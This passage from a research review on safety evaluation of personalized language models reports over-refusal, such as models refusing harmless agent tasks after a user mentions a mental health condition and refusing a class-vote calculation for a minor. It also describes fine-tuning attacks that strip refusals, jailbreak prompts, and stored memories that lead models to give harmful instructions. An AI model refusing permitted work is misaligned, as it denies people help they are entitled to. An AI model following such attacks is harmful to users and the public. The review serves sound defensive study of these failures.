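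Such errors can make a model appear to have lost much of its safety behavior. The version of Qwen-3-8B that did best on ARC had a harm rate of 35.8 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for the base model. Fragments wrongly judged harmful probably account for part of the increase. For Qwen-3-4B, the harm rate tended to rise with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model and is used here as a rough sign of incoherence.

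Under the SORRY-Bench rule, the reply "FALSE" would count as a refusal because it doesn't help with the request. Xie and colleagues found the same effect when they encoded harmful requests in ciphers. Most models produced nonsense, and their fulfilment rates fell by 15 to 68 points. One judge can therefore rate a model broken by fine-tuning as very dangerous while another rates it as very safe, and neither rating shows whether the model would refuse a harmful request it could answer.

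*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) deals with the same confusion in agents that operate phones, where a harmless outcome may only mean that the agent couldn't do the task. Its test therefore starts the agent at each of 700 moments that call for a safety decision and examines its next action. For fine-tuned models, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety, and suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format the model was trained on. This matters for personalization because a user's history can also be narrow. The per-user adapters that Tan and colleagues trained on film tags also learned to give answers of a word or two.

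The two judges disagreed even on coherent text. On models tuned on Alpaca, which has ordinary written answers, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, as expected if some answers are safe without being refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth pass, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so the model appeared to be losing safety when judged by refusals but recovering it when judged by harm. The model may have learned to give more harmless answers, but the two scores agreed better for larger models, and the researchers suspect that less coherent output from small models makes the judges less accurate.

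The choice of benchmark can also determine whether fine-tuning appears to improve or reduce safety. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, its harm rate was well below the base model's on the SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on the 500 clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. The same judge scored both sets of responses. One possible reason for the difference is that SORRY-Bench includes many requests that are only potentially unsafe, such as those for legal advice, so a model could improve there while getting worse on openly harmful requests.

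Small differences in the prompt can also change how often a model fulfils a request. Xie and colleagues found that adding technical terms to a request raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 points in all eight models they tested this way. Leaving out the markers that normally surround a user's message raised it by 7 to 30 points for Llama-2 and Gemma models. A personalized system often adds text to the prompt or changes its layout, so the base, adapted and defended models also need to be tested with the same prompt format, apart from the personalization itself.

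### When the right answer depends on who asks

Every measure described so far applies one standard to everyone, but some answers are harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how long a person can go without eating. Most users would ask out of curiosity, but the answer could harm someone with an eating disorder. The paper calls a response user-specifically unsafe if it is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group.

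U-SafeBench contains 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, paired with 1,507 requests that are risky for the person asking. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The model is given both the profile and the request. The safety score is the share of risky requests it refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless requests it fulfils. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

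Across 18 models, safety averaged 18.6 percent and helpfulness 81.6 percent. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 63.8 percent on safety and 69.5 percent on helpfulness, while GPT-4o scored 31.9 and 80.0 percent. In and colleagues contrast these safety scores with another benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored 99 percent by general standards. The models did worst on physical health, averaging 10.3 percent on safety, and better on requests that might assist a crime, averaging 42.7 percent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

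On average, the profile seems to have made hardly any difference to how often the models refused, though the harmonic mean doesn't show this. A helpfulness score of 81.6 percent means that they refused 18.4 percent of harmless requests, almost exactly the same share as of risky ones. The comparison is rough because the harmless set is smaller and may contain a different mix of requests. Gemma-2-27B even refused a larger share of harmless requests (38 percent) than of risky ones (17 percent). Still, the gap between the two refusal rates helps show whether a model responds to the user or just refuses a lot. The gap was 33 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

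In and colleagues then had each model write guidelines on what to avoid with the user before answering the request. For the 15 models that could follow instructions, average safety rose from 21.3 to 28.0 percent, while helpfulness fell from 79.8 to 77.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both, reaching 83.5 and 74.6, and its gap widened to 58 points. Four of the 15 models became less safe.

U-SafeBench has the same limitation as other refusal tests, since it counts a careful, supportive answer to the question about not eating as a failure. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses graded ratings instead. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each comes with ten facts about the user, such as age, profession and emotional state, and the model answers once with these facts and once without. Evaluators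 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, for empathy and for how well it suits the user. They see the full description of the user even when the model didn't.

In one example, two users ask whether it is selfish to want everything to stop sometimes. A 27-year-old is joking about stress at work, while a 19-year-old who is considering suicide asks in earnest. Reassurance that it's fine to want a pause suits the first user but could be dangerous for the second, who needs encouragement to talk to someone or call a crisis line. An ordinary refusal test would not include this question, because it isn't a harmful request.

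Across six models, the average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2 percent improvement. Real assistants seldom start with ten facts about a user, so the researchers also built an agent called RAISE that asks for them. A search run in advance identifies the facts most worth asking about for each kind of question. During the conversation, a second component decides whether the agent has enough information to answer safely. That component alone raised the average from 2.86 to 3.56, and asking in the planned order raised it to 3.77. The total improvement was 31.6 percent, or 0.91 points on the five-point scale, with an average of 2.7 questions per user.

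Part of this improvement comes from how the score is defined. One of its three ratings measures how well the answer suits the user, and a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on it. Plotting the PENGUIN score against per-user fit would therefore count some of the same benefit twice. The rating for sensitivity to risk is closer to what most people mean by safety, and a study of the trade-off should report it separately.

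In *CASTLE*, Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same three ratings to education. They generated 92,908 Chinese and English scenarios for students aged 7 to 22, with student profiles of 14 attributes, covering 15 risks such as academic pressure, cheating and dependence on the AI. None of 18 models averaged more than 2.42 out of 5 without a profile, but scores rose above 3.0 in several areas when one was provided. In a test on 500 samples, telling the model whether the student had recently succeeded or failed at something raised the average from 2.18 to 3.90, the largest effect of any single attribute.

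Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest without a profile, but it was also the judge and one of the four models that wrote the scenarios. Jia and colleagues chose it as the judge because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human experts' scores, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o. This agreement with experts supports the broad pattern, but the judge's ranking of itself above its competitors deserves less trust.

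Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, avoid language-model judges when they score recommendations. They study assistants that suggest films and games in conversation, and define 20 sensitivities for films, such as an aversion to gore or a fear of needles. A parental guide rates each film from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including violence, sex and frightening scenes. For film m and sensitivity t, the risk is a weighted average of these ratings:

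risk(m, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) sᵢ(m) / (3 Σᵢ wᵢ(t))

If a sensitivity has a weight of 0.8 on violence and 0.2 on frightening scenes, a film rated 3 for violence and 2 for frightening scenes has a risk of (2.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.93. Warnings from a community website can raise the risk directly to 1, for instance if an animal dies in a film and the user wants to avoid that. A recommendation violates the user's limits if its risk is at least 0.66, and the violation rate is the share of such films among the top five.

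Training Llama-3.1-8B with the SafeCRS method lowered its violation rate from 21.8 to 1.2 percent. The share of suitable films it found, measured against what people had actually recommended, rose from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. GPT-5.2 found slightly more, 8.3 percent, but had a violation rate of 35.1 percent. The trained Llama's violation rate was 96.5 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, but Llama before SafeCRS training is a better baseline because it is the same model.

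The training used the same lookup that later scored the results, which favors the trained model. However, human raters also found violations in fewer than 0.5 percent of recommendations from two other models trained this way. The lookup misses some violations. In an audit of 50 test cases, raters judged that only 74 percent of the recommendations it had kept as suitable respected the user's limits. A model can also have a low violation rate because it does the task poorly, as with the one-word answers. One system had a violation rate of 0.17 percent on the games test but found only 0.36 percent of the right games.

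### Universal and user-specific standards

Personalization can improve safety as these benchmarks define it, but this definition can conflict with a universal test. Suppose Mara is recovering from an eating disorder and her profile mentions it. The same assistant answers 100 requests that are harmful no matter who makes them and 50 that are risky mainly for her, first without the profile and then with it.

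| Result | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Universal requests refused | 94 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Universal requests answered harmfully | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Requests risky for Mara handled safely | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

With the profile, the model gives supportive, harmless answers to four requests about extreme dieting that it used to refuse. This lowers the refusal rate by 4 percentage points, but the attack success rate stays the same, and the share of requests that the model handles safely for Mara rises from 20 to 76 percent. Readers who saw only the refusal rate would conclude that personalization had made the assistant less safe.

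The best argument for a universal standard is that many harms fall on other people. Instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a user shouldn't be able to unlock them by writing a suitable profile. A universal test also requires no personal data, and its results are easy to compare because every user's model gets the same requests. But it misses cases like the 19-year-old's question. Wu and colleagues argue that a single standard of harm is inadequate in areas like health and emotional support, where a person's situation can change the effect of a harmless-looking answer. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) makes a similar case for models that also take images.

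User-specific standards only work if the system knows the relevant facts about the user, which U-SafeBench supplies directly. In and colleagues suggest inferring these facts from past conversations, but Zhang and colleagues found that people often doubt the facts that models extract from real conversations. A wrong guess about someone's health could lead to refusals that the user can't explain. Even correct information can lead to too much restriction. U-SafeBench counts it as a failure if an assistant tells a person with an arson conviction how to light a fire quickly, or orders beer for someone with an alcohol use disorder, though many people would think the user should decide whether to order the beer. Jia and colleagues also warn that others could use student profiles to label students.

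*PSG-Agent* (2025) uses a user's profile to estimate the risk of each request from 0 to 100, then chooses whether to allow it, allow it with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, or refuse outright. A test that recorded which of these responses the model chose would be fairer to users than one that rewards only refusal.

The definition from In and colleagues creates little conflict between the two standards, because it only adds restrictions for some users and leaves the restrictions that protect everybody in place. The standards do conflict when a profile loosens a restriction. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how stored personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate, so that the model infers the user's intentions from that context and overlooks the request itself. A user-specific benchmark like PENGUIN wouldn't reveal this problem, since its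 scenarios contain ordinary questions from vulnerable people, but a universal test run with the profile in place could.

It therefore makes sense to report both scores separately. If Mara's assistant became more careful about food but also started helping with scams, an average of the two could show an improvement, even though the right response would be to keep the profile and repair the refusals. To check for over-refusal, the universal test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the user-specific test needs its requests repeated for users who face no special risk.

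## Ordinary users and attackers as test conditions

A safety score depends on the data the model learned from before the test, whether the safety standard is universal or user-specific. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a chat model from Llama-2-7B that gave harmful responses to 3.3 percent of a set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned that model on different datasets, keeping the test requests and the judge the same. The rate rose to 29.7 percent after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, to 32.3 percent after Alpaca, and to 64.0 percent after 100 explicitly harmful question-answer pairs. We can therefore learn little about personalization from a rate of 30 or 60 percent until we know the test condition: what the adaptation data contained, how the test requests were worded and who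 controlled the training.

### From harmless data to hostile training

Four conditions are common. The table lists them from least to most hostile.

| Condition | Adaptation data or context | Test requests | Who controls the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Harmless | Harmful, in plain words | The provider, if there is any training |
| Personal phrasing | Harmless | Harmful, worded as this user would word them | The provider, if there is any training |
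| Mixed data | Partly harmful | Harmful, in plain words | The provider |
| Hostile training | Whatever the adversary chooses | Harmful, in plain words | The adversary |

Direct requests and personal phrasing are benign-user conditions. "Benign" describes the user's data, not the test requests, which are harmful. A user with an innocent history may ask for something dangerous out of anger or curiosity, and the test measures whether personalization has made the model more willing to help.

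Plain requests are easy to reuse across models, but few users phrase their requests that way. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* therefore adds 1,986 requests that a language model reworded to suit a particular user's life and history. Each is a single sentence without the elaborate wording of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). For a fair comparison, the stateless baseline (the same assistant without the user's memories) must also be tested on the reworded requests.

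Mixed data and hostile training are attack conditions, although harmful examples can also get into a user's data by accident. With mixed data, the provider can still filter the examples or stop the training early, but it can do neither when an adversary holds the weights. An ordinary user can also be attacked, for instance by downloading an adapter that someone has tampered with.

More hostile conditions don't always do more damage. When Hsiung and colleagues trained their model on 100 harmless examples, all requests for lists, its harmful-response rate rose to 69.7 percent, higher than after training on the 100 harmful pairs. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses only ten harmless question-answer pairs. It lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 74 to 6 percent and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct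 from 100 to 22 percent. A test that uses harmless-looking data may therefore still represent an attacker rather than an ordinary user. Someone who mostly asks an assistant for lists could also have a damaging history without any bad intent, so a study should also report how it selected its data.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested SaLoRA, the defense that shields refusal features from the adapter's changes. They trained on 5,000 examples, all harmless in one condition and 5 percent harmful in the other. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

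| Model | Training data | Before training | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Harmless | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 82 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Harmless | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 100 | 6 | 12 |

Models with SaLoRA refuse 99 percent of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning but only 12 percent after an attack, so the result a paper reports depends on which condition it tests. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the method suits harmless fine-tuning better than attacks. Its weakness against attacks is clear, but the evidence that it helps ordinary users is thin, because plain LoRA barely reduced these models' refusals when the data was harmless and left SaLoRA hardly any damage to prevent.

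### The mixed-data protocol

Research on defenses for fine-tuning usually relies on mixed data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, follow the common protocol, which imitates a company that fine-tunes a model on whatever data a customer uploads:

1. The provider gives the model safety training, including any defense that belongs at this stage.
2. The provider fine-tunes it on an ordinary task mixed with harmful examples. In the main experiment, a Llama-2-7B model learns from 1,000 examples, of which 800 are GSM8K mathematics problems and 200 are harmful requests with compliant answers.
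3. The researchers report two numbers. The harmful score is the percentage of 699 harmful requests that get a response flagged by a moderation model, and task accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 test problems that the model solves.

Antibody intervenes in both training stages. During safety training, it looks for weights from which a small change can't make harmful answers much more likely. If L_harm(θ) is the model's average prediction loss on harmful answers at weights θ, Antibody tries to reduce

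L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), taken over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ

When this difference is small, harmful examples have little influence at the start of fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, Antibody then compares how probable the model finds the answer yᵢ in each training example with how probable it finds a standard refusal to the same prompt xᵢ:

rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(refusal | xᵢ)], wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

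Here π is the model's probability for a response, wᵢ is the example's weight within its batch, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. In a batch of two with τ = 1, a mathematics example with r = 2 would get 95 percent of the weight and a harmful one with r = −1 would get 5 percent. Antibody also trains the model in advance to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update, so that these weights stay reliable.

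In the main experiment, the harmful score was 23.9 percent without a defense. The first component lowered it to 13.0, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4, and adding the advance refusal training lowered it to 1.2.

Nguyen and colleagues compared Antibody with three other defenses. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that refusals survive later changes. Booster makes the model learn less from a simulated harmful update. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples during fine-tuning. The first four columns of numbers are harmful scores at different shares of harmful data, and the last two are task accuracies, all in percent.

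| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | Accuracy at 0% | Accuracy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.05 | 10.68 | 15.59 | 23.94 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Vaccine | 1.29 | 7.15 | 13.07 | 23.60 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Lisa | 0.95 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 5.86 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Booster | 1.38 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 9.06 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Antibody | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 15.8 | 15.1 |

The 0 percent column is the benign-user test, and the methods score almost the same on it. The best defense differs from no defense by about eight of the 699 responses, and Vaccine differs from Booster by less than one. With 20 percent harmful data, Booster is far ahead of Vaccine. The ranking also changes with the share of harmful data: Booster beats Lisa at 5 and 10 percent but loses to it at 20. A curve over several shares is therefore more useful than one figure, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by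 Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports one for shares from 0 to 20 percent.

For benign users, this design can show whether learning an ordinary task weakens safety and whether a defense interferes with that learning. Only the results with 0 percent harmful examples apply to these users, but papers often present the results at 20 percent first. Few ordinary users have a history in which one in five examples is a harmful request with a compliant answer.

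Even the results at 0 percent describe only one kind of user. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports fine-tuning on GSM8K, where plain LoRA substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Accuracy on mathematics can't measure how well a model fits an individual user, and it might miss a drawback of how Antibody weights examples. If a nurse's history contains questions about overdoses that the model tends to refuse, Antibody could give those examples little weight, and the model would learn less about her.

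Attack results also depend on the choice of task. Antibody had the lowest average harmful score over four tasks, but on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it scored 24.2 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for Lisa. The AlpacaEval comparison is less certain because the experiment used a single run and more passes over the data. Still, general instructions resemble conversations with a personal assistant more closely than mathematics problems do.

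### What happens when hostile training continues

Antibody's weighting works only when the provider runs the fine-tuning. Someone who holds the model's weights can skip that step and train for as long as they like. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined how well defenses hold up in this situation.

They first surveyed fifteen defenses. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers, and others are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. All of them rely on assumptions about the attack, for example that it will change the weights only slightly or that it will resemble a short simulated attack. After release, an attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

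Zloczower and colleagues then applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They trained every defended model, and an undefended copy of each, on harmful examples alone at three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, and general ability as accuracy on 600 questions. They call the resulting plots cost curves because the horizontal axis shows how much training the attacker has had to do.

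All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, which never exceeded 0.069, though VAA had already reduced general ability to 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Each run used a single random seed, and this defense might also fail under longer training than was tested.

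Testing after only one length of training can be misleading, whether the test comes early or late. Vaccine on Llama-2 had a harmfulness of 0.013 at release and 0.393 at the end of the run at the highest learning rate, so a sufficiently early test would have made it look effective. For VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the run. A test at the end would make the model look safer than it was at the peak, but much of the apparent improvement may come from its loss of general ability.

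Harmless training can follow a different course. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety usually recovered in the later passes. A short test could therefore overstate the loss for ordinary users and understate the damage an attacker can do. For ordinary users, safety matters at the point where the provider would stop training. In these experiments that would usually have been the last pass, where task accuracy was generally highest. To assess attackers, a study needs to measure safety throughout training rather than at a single point.

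### Expected harm

To choose between two methods, we need some way to weigh the conditions against each other. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the risk of misuse as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. If we count every harmful response as equally bad, a simple version for personalized models is

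H = (1 − q) × h_benign + q × h_attack

where h_benign and h_attack are the rates of harmful responses in the two conditions, and q is the share of harmful requests that come from hostile use.

Suppose method A has a rate of 1 percent with benign users and 20 percent under attack, while method B has rates of 0.5 and 60 percent.

| Share of hostile use, q | H for method A | H for method B |
|---|---|---|
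| 0% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1.19% | 1.10% |
| 2% | 1.38% | 1.69% |
| 10% | 2.90% | 6.45% |

Method B is better when less than about 1.2 percent of use is hostile, and method A is better above that. The threshold is the hostile share q at which B's advantage with ordinary users, 0.5 × (1 − q), equals its disadvantage under attack, 40 × q, so q = 0.5/40.5.

That threshold depends on how much damage each harmful response does and on the length of the attack. If a harmful response to an attacker does ten times as much damage as one to an ordinary user, the threshold drops to about 0.12 percent. If A's 20 percent came from a short attack, and longer training raised it to 58 percent while B stayed at 60, B would be the better choice until hostile use reached 20 percent.

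Nobody has a reliable figure for q. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real use. They list Claude 3 Haiku as refusing 97.8 percent of self-harm requests, which make up 0.05 percent of real use, and 84.8 percent of sexual content requests, which make up 5.93 percent. By their formula, about one in 91,000 of all requests would be a self-harm request that the model fails to refuse, and about one in 111 would be a sexual content request that it fails to refuse. (Their table prints a lower product for sexual content, but it doesn't match the formula.) These data show what people ask about, but not how many of those people are hostile.

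The value of q also depends on how people access the model. Hostile training is possible if users can download the weights, but not if they can only write a profile for a hosted assistant. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow the expected harm from open weights to exceed that from a public service, though their values for this adjustment are illustrative guesses.

### Which condition should come first

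Researchers disagree about whether the main result should come from tests with ordinary users or with attackers. One argument for ordinary users is that there are so many of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare failures will happen. Over a million harmful requests from ordinary users, method A would give 10,000 harmful answers and method B 5,000. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* attributes these failures to truthful memories from everyday conversations, so they don't require an attacker.

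Attack tests also leave out harms that depend on the user's situation. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rate how likely advice is to harm a particular person and how severe the harm would be. Telling someone with no income to take on major debt gets the highest rating for likelihood, even though the user hasn't requested anything harmful.

One argument for making attack results the headline measure is that tests with benign users often fail to separate good defenses from bad ones. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), three defended models refused every harmful prompt before an attack and only 20 to 50 percent afterwards. The paper calls the post-attack results the important ones because they describe the model a user actually receives, but this holds only for users whose data contained harmful examples. A better argument is that attackers look for the weakest model and may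 do far more damage each time they succeed, so a small share of hostile users can account for most of the harm.

A study of personalization should report results for benign users first, covering both direct requests and personal phrasing. Training only on harmful examples doesn't fit the model to any ordinary user, so it produces no personalization gain to compare with the loss of safety. If users can upload training data or download the weights, the same table should also include the attack results, the share of harmful data and the length of training. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights has reason to put the attack results first, since it can't withdraw the weights if a defense fails.

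## What user profiles and memories do to refusals and harmful answers

Profiles and memories can change a model's refusals without changing its weights. Some studies find that models refuse more when they know something about the user, while others find that they give more harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 has shown both effects. All of these studies use harmless user context, so apart from one jailbreak test, they describe ordinary users.

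### Identities and short biographies

Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) ran one of the first studies to score safety and ability together, *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*. They added one sentence about the user to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions: "You are a helpful assistant. I am {identity}." The 31 identities covered religion, race, gender, age, sexuality, disability and political affiliation. Models often mistook the user's identity for their own. For example, one model that was told the user was a senior citizen began its answer with "Let's see, my dear." The researchers therefore had to word the prompt carefully.

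Safety was the percentage of unsafe prompts that did not get a harmful response, measured mostly on Do-Not-Answer, a set of about 940 requests that a model should decline. Utility was accuracy on tests such as MMLU, so the "trade-off" in the title is between safety and general ability, not between safety and how well the model fits individual users.

To compare models, Vijjini and colleagues defined a personalization bias score:

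PB = √(average over users u of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

f(u) is the pair of safety and utility scores for identity u, μ is the average pair over all identities, and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean distance between two points. Suppose a model scores 94 on safety and 70 on utility for one user, and 90 and 67 for another. The average pair is (92, 68.5), and both users are 2.5 points from it, so PB is 2.5.

The PB formula leaves out the model's score with no identity. PB would be 2.5 whether that safety score was 85, meaning both identities made the model safer, or 98, meaning both made it less safe. PB therefore measures how unequally a model treats users and does not measure retained safety. Random variation also raises PB. Three runs of GPT-3.5 with no identity gave an MMLU accuracy of 69.6 percent, plus or minus 2.4 points, and accuracy fell outside that range for only 12 of the 31 identities.

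PB ranged from 1.63 to 4.76 for the open models. Compared with the no-identity baseline, every identity made GPT-3.5 safer, and most made it less accurate. Most identities also made Llama-2-70B slightly safer. Calling the user a minor usually raised safety across models, while "non-binary person" tended to lower it. As the number of identities combined in one description increased from two to ten, safety gradually rose and utility gradually fell.

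Some of the extra caution was misplaced. When told that the user was a minor, Llama-3-8B refused to calculate how many of the 80 votes in a class election went to the loser, responding that it couldn't give guidance on illegal or harmful activities.

Four prompts told Llama-3.1-8B to treat users alike. The best one lowered PB from 3.53 to 1.84, but these prompts often reduced utility as well. They may also work partly by making the model ignore the user. In a separate check, the model could identify the user 92 percent of the time with the original prompt, but only 25 percent of the time with the best defense. The size of the improvement is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 1.98 as the undefended score for the same model and prompt, which would make the drop to 1.84 very small.

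A similar shift toward caution appears in newer models that carry out tasks with tools. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on the 176 harmful tasks of the AgentHarm benchmark and their harmless counterparts. Each model received every task alone, after a short biography, and after the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The biography describes a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. GPT-4o scored how fully the agent completed each task, and a second judge recorded whether the agent refused at any point.

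The table compares results with the biography plus disclosure to results with no biography. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Completion of harmful tasks | Completion of harmless tasks | Refusal of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −9.7* | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −6.6* | −2.0 | +1.1 |
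| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.7 | −5.3* | +1.1 |
| GPT 5-mini | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −1.4 | −10.4* | +4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.8* | −12.8* | +13.1* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −4.0* | −8.1* | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.1 | −14.9* | +18.2* |

All eight models completed less of the harmful tasks, but the change was reliable for only four. The biography alone had a reliable effect on these tasks only for DeepSeek 3.2, and adding the disclosure to an existing biography had no reliable effect for any model.

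Six of the eight models lost more on harmless tasks than they gained in safety on harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had little room to improve because it completed only 5.5 percent of the harmful work without the disclosure, but the disclosure raised its refusals of harmless tasks from 28 to 46 percent. Refusals probably don't explain the whole loss. GPT 5.2's completion of harmless tasks fell by 10.4 points while its refusals rose by only 4.5 points, so the extra text may also have disrupted its work.

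Yildirim also added a simple jailbreak prompt to the harmful tasks. DeepSeek 3.2 then refused none of them, with or without a biography, and Gemini 3 Pro completed about 5 points more harmful work with the biography than without it. A biography therefore can't replace a defense against jailbreaks.

The cause of the extra caution is unclear. A model might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a safety filter might react to the words "mental health", or the added text might compete with the task instructions. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. But for several models, most of the reduction in harm came with the biography alone, which contains nothing about health.

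### Memories that fit the request

When a user makes a harmful request, a memory system tends to retrieve related details of the user's life, whereas a biography stays the same for every request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* uses the PS-Bench benchmark to test how those details affect the model's response.

The benchmark has ten personas, whose histories come from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues made for testing memory. The 272 conversations cover everyday matters such as routines, hobbies, work and plans. Five memory frameworks (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) store these histories differently, and each retrieves three memories per request. The 750 harmful requests in the test set come mostly from existing safety benchmarks and cover eight categories, such as self-harm, financial crime and abuse. The stateless baseline uses the same prompt template.

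The table shows attack success rates averaged over the eight categories. An automatic classifier labeled the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3 percent of a sample of 160.

| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
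| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

The average rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of model and framework, by between 3.7 and 21.9 percentage points. The changes varied much more across individual categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers about self-harm 1 percent of the time without memory and 20 to 40 percent of the time with it. GPT-4o-mini's rate for abuse was already 52 percent without memory and fell slightly with four of the five frameworks.

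Results on privacy requests depend on what the system has stored, since an assistant can't reveal an address it doesn't have. Adding invented addresses and phone numbers to the histories raised GPT-4o's rate on these requests with A-Mem from 7.4 to 26.8 percent.

The paper's explanation is that personal context makes a harmful request look legitimate, which it calls "intent legitimation". In its main example, the assistant has stored that a persona named Audrey goes hiking. The assistant then interprets a malicious request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions, although the same model refuses when it has no memories.

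If this explanation is right, a memory should increase harmful answers most when its subject matches the request. To test this, the researchers wrote 50 extra conversations about five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. They added the conversations on each theme to the histories of two personas it suited and left the harmful requests unchanged. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories related to the added theme. In other categories, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

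This is the best evidence for intent legitimation, because a general weakening of refusals should have affected all categories. It rests on only two personas per theme, though, and a language model matched the personas to the themes.

Evidence from a model's internal states supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The test used the direction in Qwen3-8B's internal states that best separated plainly harmful requests from ordinary ones. Harmful requests without memories lay near the harmful end, and the same requests moved toward the harmless end when A-Mem retrieved memories for them. The model may have inferred a better motive, but adding any harmless text to a prompt might cause a similar shift, and the test included no comparison with harmless text unrelated to the user. It also covered only one small model. A reminder not to let memories justify a request also reduced harmful answers,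 but it also instructs the model to refuse dangerous requests in general, so its success doesn't show whether memories change the motive the model infers.

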